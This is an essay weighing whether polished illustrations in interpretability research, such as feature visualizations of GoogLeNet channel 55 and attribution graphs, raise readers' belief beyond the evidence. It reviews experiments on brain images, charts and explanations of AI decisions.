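# Do polished visual explanations make interpretability claims more persuasive than the evidence warrants?

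## What an illustrated interpretability article shows, and what critics allege

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what the parts of a neural network compute. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, so no programmer decides what a given part is for, and researchers have to find out afterwards. Since 2017, researchers have published much of what they have found as illustrated, interactive web articles rather than conventional papers.

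Illustrated interpretability articles are unusually good to look at, and critics think that is part of the problem. They say the images, chosen examples and diagrams lead readers to believe more than the evidence supports. Warrant here means the degree of belief justified by the evidence shown and how it was chosen. Whether readers' belief exceeds warrant depends a good deal on what the pictures are and how researchers make them.

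### Units and their pictures

Most of the early examples come from image classifiers, networks that name the object in a photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of each layer in such a network as a cube of numbers. Two axes of the cube correspond to positions in the image, and the third runs over channels, which are detectors that the network applies at every position. A neuron is one channel at one position, and its activation is the number in that cell. Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Here, "unit" means any neuron, channel or learned direction whose activity someone is trying to explain.

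The obvious way to explain a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These images, called dataset examples, have the great merit of being real, but they are ambiguous. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, points out that a photograph of a bird on a branch cannot show by itself whether the bird or the branch activates the unit. The survey adds that researchers commonly look at a unit's top nine images, all of which may illustrate just one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to.

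A feature visualization is a synthetic image meant to get round this. The method in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise. For every pixel, a computer can calculate whether a slight change in its value would raise or lower the unit's activation, and by how much. The full list of these answers is the gradient. Each step moves the whole image a little way along it. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, and η is a small step size, the basic update is

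x ← x + η ∇a(x)

and the process runs until the activation is high. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran a refined version of this rule for 2,560 steps per image, usually with the activation of a whole channel as the target.

Following the gradient without constraints produces an unrecognisable image, which *Feature Visualization* describes as "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns", even though the unit responds to it strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularizers. Some penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages legitimate edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to small movements survive. The 2017 images were shifted by up to 16 pixels, rotated by up to five degrees and rescaled by up to five per cent. The strongest constraint is a learned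 prior, a second model that has learned what natural images look like and keeps the search close to them. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that it may be impossible to tell which parts of the image came from the network under study and which came from the prior.

*"I know it when I see it"* (Offert, 2017) is an early criticism of this step. It calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because the image is legible only after someone has translated it into human terms. Offert concludes that researchers who want intuitive explanations should show many images of a network's internal states instead of single ones. On his view, a reader who judges such an image by intuition is judging the translation as well as the network. That seems right, but the objection is stronger for some kinds of regularization than for others. A penalty on noise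 contains no information about whiskers, so if whiskers appear in the image, they presumably come at least partly from the network. That inference is much weaker with a learned prior, which may itself encode whiskers.

### Features and attribution graphs

Language models work on text, so articles about them mostly show text and diagrams. These articles usually analyze features, which are directions in a model's activations. Researchers find them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations using a few active features from a large set. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company's site for its interpretability research, describes one such project from 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, as extracting "a large number of interpretable features" from a very small language model. Researchers generally label a feature by reading the passages on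 which it is most active. These passages are also dataset examples, so they have the same bird-and-branch problem.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quotes Anthropic's description of the aim, which is to "trace the chain of intermediate steps" between a specific prompt and the response. The method is less direct than that phrase suggests. The blogger ht0324 explains in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features imitate some of the original model's layers. They then draw the influences among active features, the pieces of the prompt, and error terms that stand for whatever the imitation missed. A reader of the graph is therefore relying on the imitation being accurate,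 every node being labeled correctly, and the prompt being a fair choice.

### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Most of the articles at issue appeared in two publications, Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread. Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning that launched in March 2017. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, announced it as a medium in which readers could work directly with models instead of reading about them in a PDF. Distill's guide for authors requires outstanding communication, scientific integrity and openness about weaknesses, and warns that a suitable article often takes more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Distill's editors (2021), in *Distill Hiatus*, paused the volunteer-run journal, citing burnout, and recommended that authors publish such articles themselves. Anthropic also preferred interactive articles and no longer had a journal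 to send them to, so it published them on its own site, the Thread.

### One unit, from image to method

Channel 55 of layer mixed4e in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), a Google image classifier, is a good example because it appears in three articles over three years. *Feature Visualization* introduces it as a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

The image comes first. A single optimized picture might show only one side of a unit, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several at once and added a term that rewards them for differing. For each picture they recorded how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds together, a table known as a Gram matrix, G. The diversity term is the negative sum, over all pairs of pictures a and b, of the cosine similarity between their tables:

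C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec Gₐ · vec G_b) / (‖vec Gₐ‖ ‖vec G_b‖)

Maximising C together with the activation pushes the pictures to differ from one another, while each must still activate the unit. The authors warn that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. For channel 55, the method produced pictures in which they saw cats, foxes and cars.

A person then has to interpret the pictures and put a label on the unit, and the published labels differ. The 2017 caption lists cats, foxes and cars. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions neurons that respond to "cat" and "car". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) describes the same unit as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. All three descriptions could be reasonable interpretations of the same pictures, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much room there was for another.

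The claim about the unit goes further than the label. It holds that ordinary photographs of these objects activate the channel, and that the list of objects is more or less complete. Dataset examples printed beside the synthetic pictures give some support to the first part, but completeness is harder to show. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also insist that the unit is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, because its feature visualizations contain eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Channel 55 gets far less scrutiny in these articles than curve detectors, a family of simpler units in the same network. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence, including tests with artificial curves drawn at controlled angles and a hand-built replacement for the circuit, and still allow that the units might occasionally fire for something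 else.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) draws a cautious conclusion about networks from this unit, saying that examples like it "suggest that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". One genuine counterexample is enough to show that neurons do not always stand for single ideas, so if the description of channel 55 is right, the inference is sound and it hardly matters whether the channel is typical. Google Research's announcement of the article makes a broader claim that needs much more evidence. It presents the network as building up abstractions over its layers, from edges to textures to patterns to parts of objects. Because this claim is about how units in general behave, a few excellent grids of pictures support it only if they resemble the pictures left out.

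The diverse pictures of channel 55 revealed a mixture, so the case also promotes the method of making diverse pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call feature visualization one of the most promising directions in interpretability, but add that it will never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. *Zoom In* makes the stronger argument that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because the optimizer put everything in the image there to make the neuron fire more. The optimizer does show that this image excites this unit, but not that the object a person recognises in the image is what excites the unit in ordinary photographs. The regularizers also shape the image.

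### The charge

The fullest early statement of the complaint is *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a position paper by Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook. They warn of the "seductive allure of visualization" and argue that "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it represents its subject faithfully. They say pictures of single units encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for some definite part of the network's task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. The second assumption is easy to overlook in the story of channel 55, since a unit can respond to something without the network depending on it. Leavitt and Morcos cite the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text model that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When other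 researchers disabled it, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely suffered.

Put as an argument, the charge has four premises, the last of which is really its conclusion:

1. Presentation raises belief independently of the evidence.
2. The pictures can misdescribe the units, or the units shown are untypical.
3. Readers cannot detect this from the article.
4. So belief exceeds warrant.

The argument has gaps. To blame polish in particular, a critic has to show that presentation affects belief and that it raises belief in claims the evidence does not support. If polished diagrams do raise belief, a reader who began too sceptical might end up believing about the right amount. If presentation has no effect, but the pictures mislead readers who cannot tell, belief would still exceed what the evidence warrants. In that case a plain table of the same hand-picked cases would mislead them just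 as much, and the fault would lie in the selection. Showing that pictures can misdescribe their subject also does not establish how often they do, which determines how far belief exceeds the evidence.

Leavitt and Morcos base their claim about the effect of presentation mainly on the appeal of the images. They report no experiment comparing readers who saw a claim with its pictures to readers who saw it without them. Willison (2017) called *Feature Visualization* "another gorgeous paper" in *7th November 2017*, a post on his link blog, which shows that he admired the paper's looks but not that they made him more likely to believe its claims.

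The charge does not apply equally to all work in the field. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) restates Leavitt and Morcos's complaint, but says that work that intervenes on a network's internals appears to come closer to their standard because it more often includes falsifiable hypotheses. It also finds structural limits in that work. A polished attribution graph can still yield testable predictions, which give readers more to go on than its appearance.

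Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the network computes. The two can differ in feature visualization. Unconstrained optimization produces a noisy image that strongly activates the unit but is unconvincing. Adding constraints makes the image plausible. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* notes that much of the adjustment researchers make to these images aims to remove high-frequency patterns that the neurons often respond to strongly. Removing them may well be justified if the question is how the network handles ordinary photographs, where such patterns seldom occur. But if the question is what the unit responds to on any input, the cleaned-up image leaves out a large part of the answer.

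The charge also does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. Leavitt and Morcos say that visual inspection can lead, "intentionally or unintentionally", to cherry-picking, which means choosing examples because they support a claim without saying how many one examined. An author who wants to be understood will naturally choose the clearest case, and these articles often disclose such choices. A caption in *Feature Visualization* says that the directions on display were "hand-picked for interpretability". *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* says that some units received whole articles of analysis while many others got only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". *Zoom In* says that it may be giving "an overly rosy picture" and then presents channel 55 as a corrective. These disclosures matter to the premise about detection because an attentive reader can find them, but that reader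 cannot tell from them how favourable the selection was.

*Zoom In* also responds to critics who find this kind of research too qualitative. It argues that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and still changed the world. The Thread's 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* returns to this argument.

### The authors' own standard

The people who made the images warned, before most of their critics did, that the images could mislead. *Feature Visualization* asks, "Do our examples show us the full picture?", and answers that even genuine examples can mislead by showing only one facet of a unit. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* included a section titled "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?"

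The interfaces depend on a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each unit's activation with a feature visualization of that unit, so a reader sees a small picture of a floppy ear instead of an index number. Other diagrams use these icons to show which units contributed to the network classifying a photograph as a Labrador retriever. The scheme is elegant, but a misleading icon will mislead readers in every diagram that uses it.

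The authors name two concerns. The first is whether neurons keep a consistent meaning across images and whether feature visualization shows that meaning accurately. They answer that many neurons in GoogLeNet do seem meaningful, which they checked by making visualizations without a learned prior, inspecting dataset examples across the whole range of activation, and generating diverse pictures. They concede that many other neurons, including those that respond to both cats and cars, have no such clean meaning, and suggest that an interface could show several pictures per neuron or switch to better-chosen directions. The second concern is attribution, the calculation of how much one part of a network contributed to another. They acknowledge recent findings that many attribution methods are unreliable, but argue that the calculation is sound between adjacent layers, where the relation is nearly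 linear. For layers further apart, they rely on their own experience, which is weaker support.

Outside that section, the authors say that they chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". This admission may matter as much as anything in the section. The choice is sensible for showing what an interface could do, but it raises the question of whether the network is typical, as well as the units within it. A reader who assumes that GoogLeNet is an average network will be too optimistic about how interpretable other networks are.

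The authors end the section by writing that a key marker of trustworthiness will be "interfaces that do not mislead", meaning that people who use the information on display should not unknowingly draw incorrect conclusions about the model. They credit a similar principle to earlier work on data visualization, acknowledge that their own interfaces could improve, and call for research that combines machine learning with the study of human-computer interaction. This is a stricter test than accuracy, because an article whose pictures are all correct could still fail if readers mistook the units shown for typical ones. Showing that an article meets this standard requires finding out what readers conclude, as well as checking the network, and the 2018 article reports no study of that kind.

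## Whether attractive pictures raise belief

When *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came out, psychologists had already spent a decade studying what readers conclude from scientific pictures, though many of the pictures showed brains. Their experiments, and later ones on charts and on explanations of AI decisions, are the best evidence about the first premise of the charge, that presentation raises belief independently of the evidence.

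Some of the apparent disagreement between the experimenters arises because they did not all measure the same thing. Belief is how far a reader accepts a claim. Felt understanding is how satisfying an explanation seems and how well the reader thinks they have grasped it. Real understanding is what the reader can then predict or work out correctly. Leavitt and Morcos warn about "a strong feeling of comprehension", which is felt understanding, but premise 1 is about belief. A picture could raise one without raising the other. It could also raise belief by improving real understanding, which would not be a problem.

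### Brain images

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) started the argument with a simple experiment. It gave 156 undergraduates three invented news stories about brain research, each with a conclusion that its data did not support. One story reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability. Every student read one story with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone. The pictures only repeated information in the text. Students then rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They gave the highest ratings to stories with a brain image, while a bar graph made no difference. Students also thought stories with either kind of picture were better written (2.92 with a brain image and 2.90 with a bar graph, against 2.77 with neither),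 even though the writing was the same.

Psychologists usually express the size of such an effect as the difference between two average ratings, M₁ and M₂, divided by the standard deviation s, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

McCabe and Castel report an effect size of .26 for the brain image, which is small even taken at face value. If two separate groups of readers differed by that much, a randomly chosen reader from the group with the picture would give a higher rating than one from the group without it about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

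Brain images are more colourful and complicated than bar graphs, which might explain why they did better. To test this, McCabe and Castel showed another 128 students one story with a brain image and one with an equally complicated map of brain activity that does not look much like a brain. The story with the brain image again scored higher, by .20, but the difference (t = 1.85) meets the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which requires predicting the direction of the effect in advance. Another 108 students read a real BBC story, *Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals*, with or without a brain image. Those who saw the image agreed more, by .40, with the conclusion that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, but were no more likely to think the headline was a good summary.

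The lie-detection result was the largest of the three and the closest to a measure of belief, but it has not replicated. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non) persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on the effect, could not find it, and ended up running ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. After pooling their data with the original study's, they concluded that a brain image had little to no influence. An effect of .40 would be very hard to miss with that many people, so the replications deserve much more weight than the original.

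BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the image may have added nothing because the lie-detection story already contained persuasive neuroscience language. That is plausible, but McCabe and Castel found their largest effect with the same story.

The design of the experiments may explain more. Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) found that brain graphics raised ratings only among people who had first seen a version without them. In McCabe and Castel's first experiment, every student saw both illustrated and unillustrated stories and could compare them. Readers of an interpretability article normally see only the illustrated version, so experiments that don't allow a comparison are a better guide to how they respond. The effect is weaker in those experiments.

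### Technical detail and the feeling of understanding

There is stronger evidence that irrelevant neuroscience text makes explanations more persuasive than that brain images do. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) ran the original experiment on text, which Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe in detail and repeat in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones merely restated it. Some of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience.

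One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition attributes the curse to frontal lobe circuitry that brain scans have linked to self-knowledge. With additions like this, 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course rated bad explanations higher. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower.

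Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, and people like longer explanations. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2015 follow-up, tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately. In its first study, with 322 people, each independently raised satisfaction. In the second, another 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In the third, with 159 people, a plain reference to the brain worked as well as jargon.

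Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. They found that adding irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect, which varied widely between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when the same people saw versions with and without the neuroscience. It was also stronger on satisfaction and self-assessed understanding than on how convincing people found the material or on mock jurors' verdicts.

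This is probably the most useful single result for premise 1, but it supports the premise only modestly. Irrelevant technical content seems to increase people's sense of understanding more than their agreement. Ikeda and colleagues (2013) found that neuroscience content led people to report better comprehension but did not change their scores on objective measures. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes this gap between satisfaction and accuracy as common and gives other examples, such as a preference for explanations that only add an empty label to the thing being explained.

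In the 2024 replication, Väth and colleagues gave the curse-of-knowledge item to biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen from 2008 to 2022 and report ratings from 887 of them on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of good explanations from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of bad ones, from −0.04 to 0.07. The study used only one item, and the results varied a lot from year to year, so it would be rash to conclude that students are no longer swayed by neuroscience.

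The online experiment by Väth and colleagues is a better test, with 430 people and 18 findings. People rated good explanations above bad ones, though by surprisingly little. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, which agrees with the 2008 result. The researchers had also expected experts to be better at telling good explanations from bad, but they found no significant evidence of this. If that holds up, expertise makes people less susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience but not noticeably better at judging explanations.

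### Charts

Attribution graphs have more in common with charts than with brain scans. In 2014, Tal and Wansink claimed that even a trivial chart can persuade. They told about 60 people recruited online that a drug cut the share of people catching a cold from 87 to 47 per cent, and showed half of them a bar chart of those two numbers. Ten of the 31 people who didn't see the chart said that the drug did not reduce illness, compared with one of the 29 who did. A second experiment, with 56 students, found a similar effect even though the version without a chart repeated the numbers in an extra sentence. In a third, adding the drug's chemical formula also made the claim more persuasive. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts and formulas persuade because they look scientific.

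The chart may instead have persuaded people by helping them see how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug had reduced illness, and found no clear difference between the groups. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, point out that this question tests memory for a round number, and that with so few students the result is compatible with a gap of up to 30 percentage points.

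Dragicevic and Jansen therefore ran the chart experiments again with a proper test of comprehension. They asked people to imagine 20 patients who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. For the first set of numbers the right answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. They measured how wrong each answer was on a log-odds scale:

error = | log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p)) |

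Here q is the proportion implied by the participant's answer and p is the true proportion. The log-odds scale magnifies differences near 0 and 1, so an error that takes the answer towards "nobody" or "everybody" counts as larger than an equal error near the middle.

| Experiment | Participants | Error with chart ÷ error without (95% interval) | Effect of chart on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: numbers spelled out in words | 123 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) | No sign of one |
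| 2: numerals added to the text-only version | 164 | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) | No sign of one |
| 3: clearer comprehension test | 176 | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) | No sign of one |
| 4: same test, US participants | 160 | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) | Lower belief |

A ratio below 1 means that people who saw the chart made smaller errors. Only the first interval excludes 1, and in that experiment people without the chart had to read the numbers as words ("eighty-seven" and "forty-seven"), which made it easier for the chart to improve on the text. Pooling all 623 participants, Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the chart probably helped understanding a little and very likely reduced belief.

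These replications are good evidence that the original effect is fragile, but they don't show that charts never persuade by their looks. In the first experiment, 90 per cent of people without the chart already believed that the drug worked, so a chart could not raise that number much, although the nine-point scales in the other experiments left more room for an increase. Dragicevic and Jansen say they cannot explain why the effect failed to appear. They also say that a 2014 study by Pandey and colleagues provides solid evidence that charts can persuade better than tables in some contexts, though not among people who start out opposed to the claim. Pandey and colleagues did not know whether their charts worked by conveying more information or by looking more persuasive.

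To show that a chart biases readers, a study also has to rule out that the chart simply helped them understand. An attribution graph might well raise belief because readers can follow it when they could not follow a table of the same influences, and that would be a reason to draw more such graphs.

### Beauty and style

None of the experiments so far varied how good a picture looked, but Lin and Thornton's *Fooled by beautiful data* (2021) did. Three of its studies used graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and in each one people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. This could be sensible, since someone who takes trouble over a graph may also take trouble over the data. A fourth study varied both how beautiful and how misleading the graphs were. People again trusted the more beautiful graphs more, and whether a graph was misleading had no detectable effect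 on their trust.

This experiment is the most direct support for the claim that polished visuals make readers too easily persuaded. However, it is a preprint, and trusting a graph isn't quite the same as believing a scientific claim that rests on it. Even so, it gives critics of illustrated interpretability articles better support than the brain-image studies do.

It is much less clear which design choices raise trust. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed 148 people plain bar charts and decorated charts of the same data. On a seven-point credibility scale, plain charts averaged 5.04, charts built from realistic images 4.88, and cartoon-style charts with hand-drawn lettering 3.76. When people had to pick the more credible of two charts, they strongly preferred the plain chart to the cartoon but had no clear preference between the plain chart and the one with realistic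 images. People better at reading charts did not give noticeably different ratings.

In a second set of experiments, 160 people ranked charts that differed in one element at a time. Colour made charts more credible, which Song and colleagues had not expected, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon bars made them less credible. According to the paper's abstract, bars made of realistic images raised credibility, but according to a label in its opening figure, they lowered it.

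In the comments, one participant trusted a decorated chart because "more effort was put into this chart". Another thought that someone must have been paid to make it look so good, and saw this as a sign of professionalism. Readers who infer from the look of a Distill article that it took a lot of work are right, but effort spent on illustration is little evidence that the illustrated units are typical.

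Polish can also make people trust a chart less. MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data* (2025) describes interviews and surveys by a team whose senior authors include Arvind Satyanarayan, a co-author of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The team found that people guess who made a chart from its style, and that this guess affects how much they trust it. Some charts looked so neat that viewers took them for advertisements and distrusted them. One person dismissed a chart by a Pulitzer-winning designer because its hand-drawn style suggested an influencer looking for attention. People still made these guesses when the researchers restored the titles and labels they had removed.

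Complexity can lower trust too, as Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues (2023) found in *Vistrust*, a large online study of science visualizations about Covid and crop disease. A visualization's topic also strongly influenced trust. So there may be no general answer to whether polish persuades. It seems to depend on what a particular audience associates with a style. Machine learning researchers, for example, might associate the look of a Distill article with a careful and well-regarded laboratory or with marketing.

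### Explanations of AI decisions

Experiments on explanations of AI decisions are closer to interpretability, though they usually concern why a model made one decision rather than what its parts compute. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time because most candidates in the data passed, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

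Eighty-three people each saw a model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of that, along with histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

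The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. Judging from the test statistic, the amount of material explained about 14 per cent of the variation in agreement, a large effect for this kind of study. Average trust scores rose from 16.8 with the least material to 25.3 with the most, and satisfaction with the explanation also rose. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in the model's predictions, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out that the model used only race and gender.

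The fairness ratings are less clear. Only one of the four questions, about fairness towards different races, showed a significant difference, with ratings of 3.9 on a seven-point scale in the group given the least material and 4.8 in each of the other groups. The groups were also small, so the figures are rough. But the experiment also measured what people did, and the extra material led them to make more mistakes by following a bad model, which shows that they believed it more than the evidence warranted.

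Correll and colleagues varied how much people saw and left aesthetic appeal to future work, so their study is not evidence about visual polish. They also chose the material to make the model look good. For instance, they showed the similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model would fail every Black man among them.

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports that visual design affects both how much people trust a model and how biased they think it is. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which studies visual explanations of biased models, reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust. This is appropriate for a biased model, since someone who understands it should trust it less. It also means that a designer could increase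 trust by making an explanation harder to understand.

Explanations can also feel useful without helping anyone decide better. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and machine. Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users were as satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, as with explanations they could act on. Spillner and colleagues (2026) found that how much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it, which is a reason for caution about every rating scale in this literature.

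Lukassen and colleagues' own experiments have limited relevance here because they used two language models in place of human readers. Across 2,730 judgments about forecasts of household energy use, written explanations raised the models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. In the first task, however, where the models estimated how far off a forecast was, most of the rise in confidence came before the written explanation was added. Average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 with the bare forecast and its inputs to 3.81 with numerical attributions and error statistics. Adding the written explanation raised it to 3.92, an increase that was not statistically significant.

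### What carries over to interpretability articles

No published experiment appears to have varied the presentation of an interpretability claim while holding its evidence fixed. The closest experiments test understanding rather than belief. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) asked people to judge which patch of an image mattered most to a unit. They did only slightly better with synthetic pictures of the unit than with no visualization. According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Borowski and colleagues had found feature visualizations helpful, but no more so than real images that strongly activate the unit. If these pictures add little understanding, even a modest effect on belief could be more than the evidence warrants, but neither result shows how large that effect is.

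Pictures in interpretability play a very different role from those in the other research. McCabe and Castel's brain images repeated what the text said, so removing them took no evidence away. A feature visualization is often the main evidence for what a unit does, so readers naturally believe the claim more when they see it, and to some extent they should. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* argues that a brain image's persuasive effect probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether the audience is motivated and able to think the message through. Images in interpretability articles are highly central, so the failure of redundant brain images to persuade is only weak reassurance about them.

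Many readers of these articles work in machine learning, and the neuroscience experiments suggest that expertise offers some protection against being persuaded by irrelevant detail. I expect that protection to be partial at best for these readers.

Weisberg's experts knew the field well enough to recognise the added neuroscience as irrelevant, but a machine learning researcher who reads about one channel of GoogLeNet has usually never looked at that channel. The experiments were also brief. Dragicevic and Jansen's participants typically finished in about two minutes, while readers can spend far longer on an illustrated article, which gives them more time both to absorb its style and to notice its caveats.

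Together, the results suggest that the most likely effect of an elaborate interpretability article is to make readers feel they understand more than they do. It could also make them believe its claims more strongly than the evidence warrants. Lin and Thornton's fourth study is the best reason to expect this, but the failed replications show how easily a plausible effect of this kind can disappear in a larger sample.

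Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same claim about channel 55, the same synthetic pictures and the same dataset examples, one in a polished interactive layout and the other in a plain grid. Each group would rate their confidence in the claim and how well they think they understand the channel, then predict which of two new photographs activates it more. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest comparing the layout's effects on belief and comprehension, both in units of d. If it raises belief by much more, some of the persuasion probably comes from appearance. Half of each group should also see a false description of the channel, to test whether polish raises belief in claims that the evidence does not support.

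Members of the public would be cheap to recruit for this, since Dragicevic and Jansen paid their participants 12 to 20 cents each. Experts would be harder to recruit. Väth and colleagues hoped for 1,000 participants and analysed ratings from 430, of whom only 84 had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field.

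## How a picture can misdescribe the unit it depicts

Even in the plainest grid, pictures of channel 55 could mislead readers if the pictures themselves are wrong. The constraints that make a synthetic image legible may add features that the unit doesn't respond to, or remove some that it does. The image also shows what activates the unit most, which may be a poor guide to the photographs that activate it moderately. Some units respond to several unrelated things, so an accurate picture of one of those things can still mislead.

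Most of the direct tests date from 2020 to 2024 and concern image classifiers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers raised similar questions about sparse autoencoder features.

### Constraints and legibility

Regularizers are meant to make the images legible, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier versions of the method "produced less recognizable images". Appearance also guided some choices in *Feature Visualization*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that maximising the network's raw score for a class gives better-looking images than maximising the class's probability, and they added a term when blending two neurons to make the blends look better. These choices are sensible for illustrations, which have to be readable, but nothing in the procedure checks that the better-looking image is also the more accurate one.

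Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to real photographs, which are the most constrained because they can only be chosen from a dataset. Weakly constrained images avoid misleading correlations, such as a branch appearing with a bird, but look unlike anything the network meets in use. Strengthening the constraints makes the images realistic but brings the correlations back. No point on this spectrum is neutral, so the only way to know whether a kind of picture is useful is to test what people can predict with it.

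### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. They showed people two photographs, one from each end of the activation range of a GoogLeNet channel, and asked which one strongly activates the channel. People answered either with no reference images or with nine other images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least. The reference images were feature visualizations on some trials and real photographs on others. The researchers had meant the reference photographs as a baseline for the feature visualizations to beat.

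In the first experiment, 10 people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. Without reference images they were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. One way to interpret these figures is to suppose that a participant knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest. Accuracy p is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

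which gives a k of 0.64 for synthetic images and 0.84 for photographs. In the second experiment, 23 people scored 72 and 91 per cent with the same arrangement of references, so k fell to 0.44 for synthetic images and hardly changed for photographs. Articles often show a single picture of each unit. With only one strongly activating image to go on, people scored about 65 per cent if it was synthetic and 73 per cent if it was a photograph.

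The photographs might have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. Their reply seems right for most claims in illustrated articles, which are about things like dogs and cars in ordinary pictures.

The second experiment also compared lay people with experts, meaning people familiar with feature visualization or at least with this type of network. It found no significant difference in performance (p = .44), although the researchers had expected the experts to do better.

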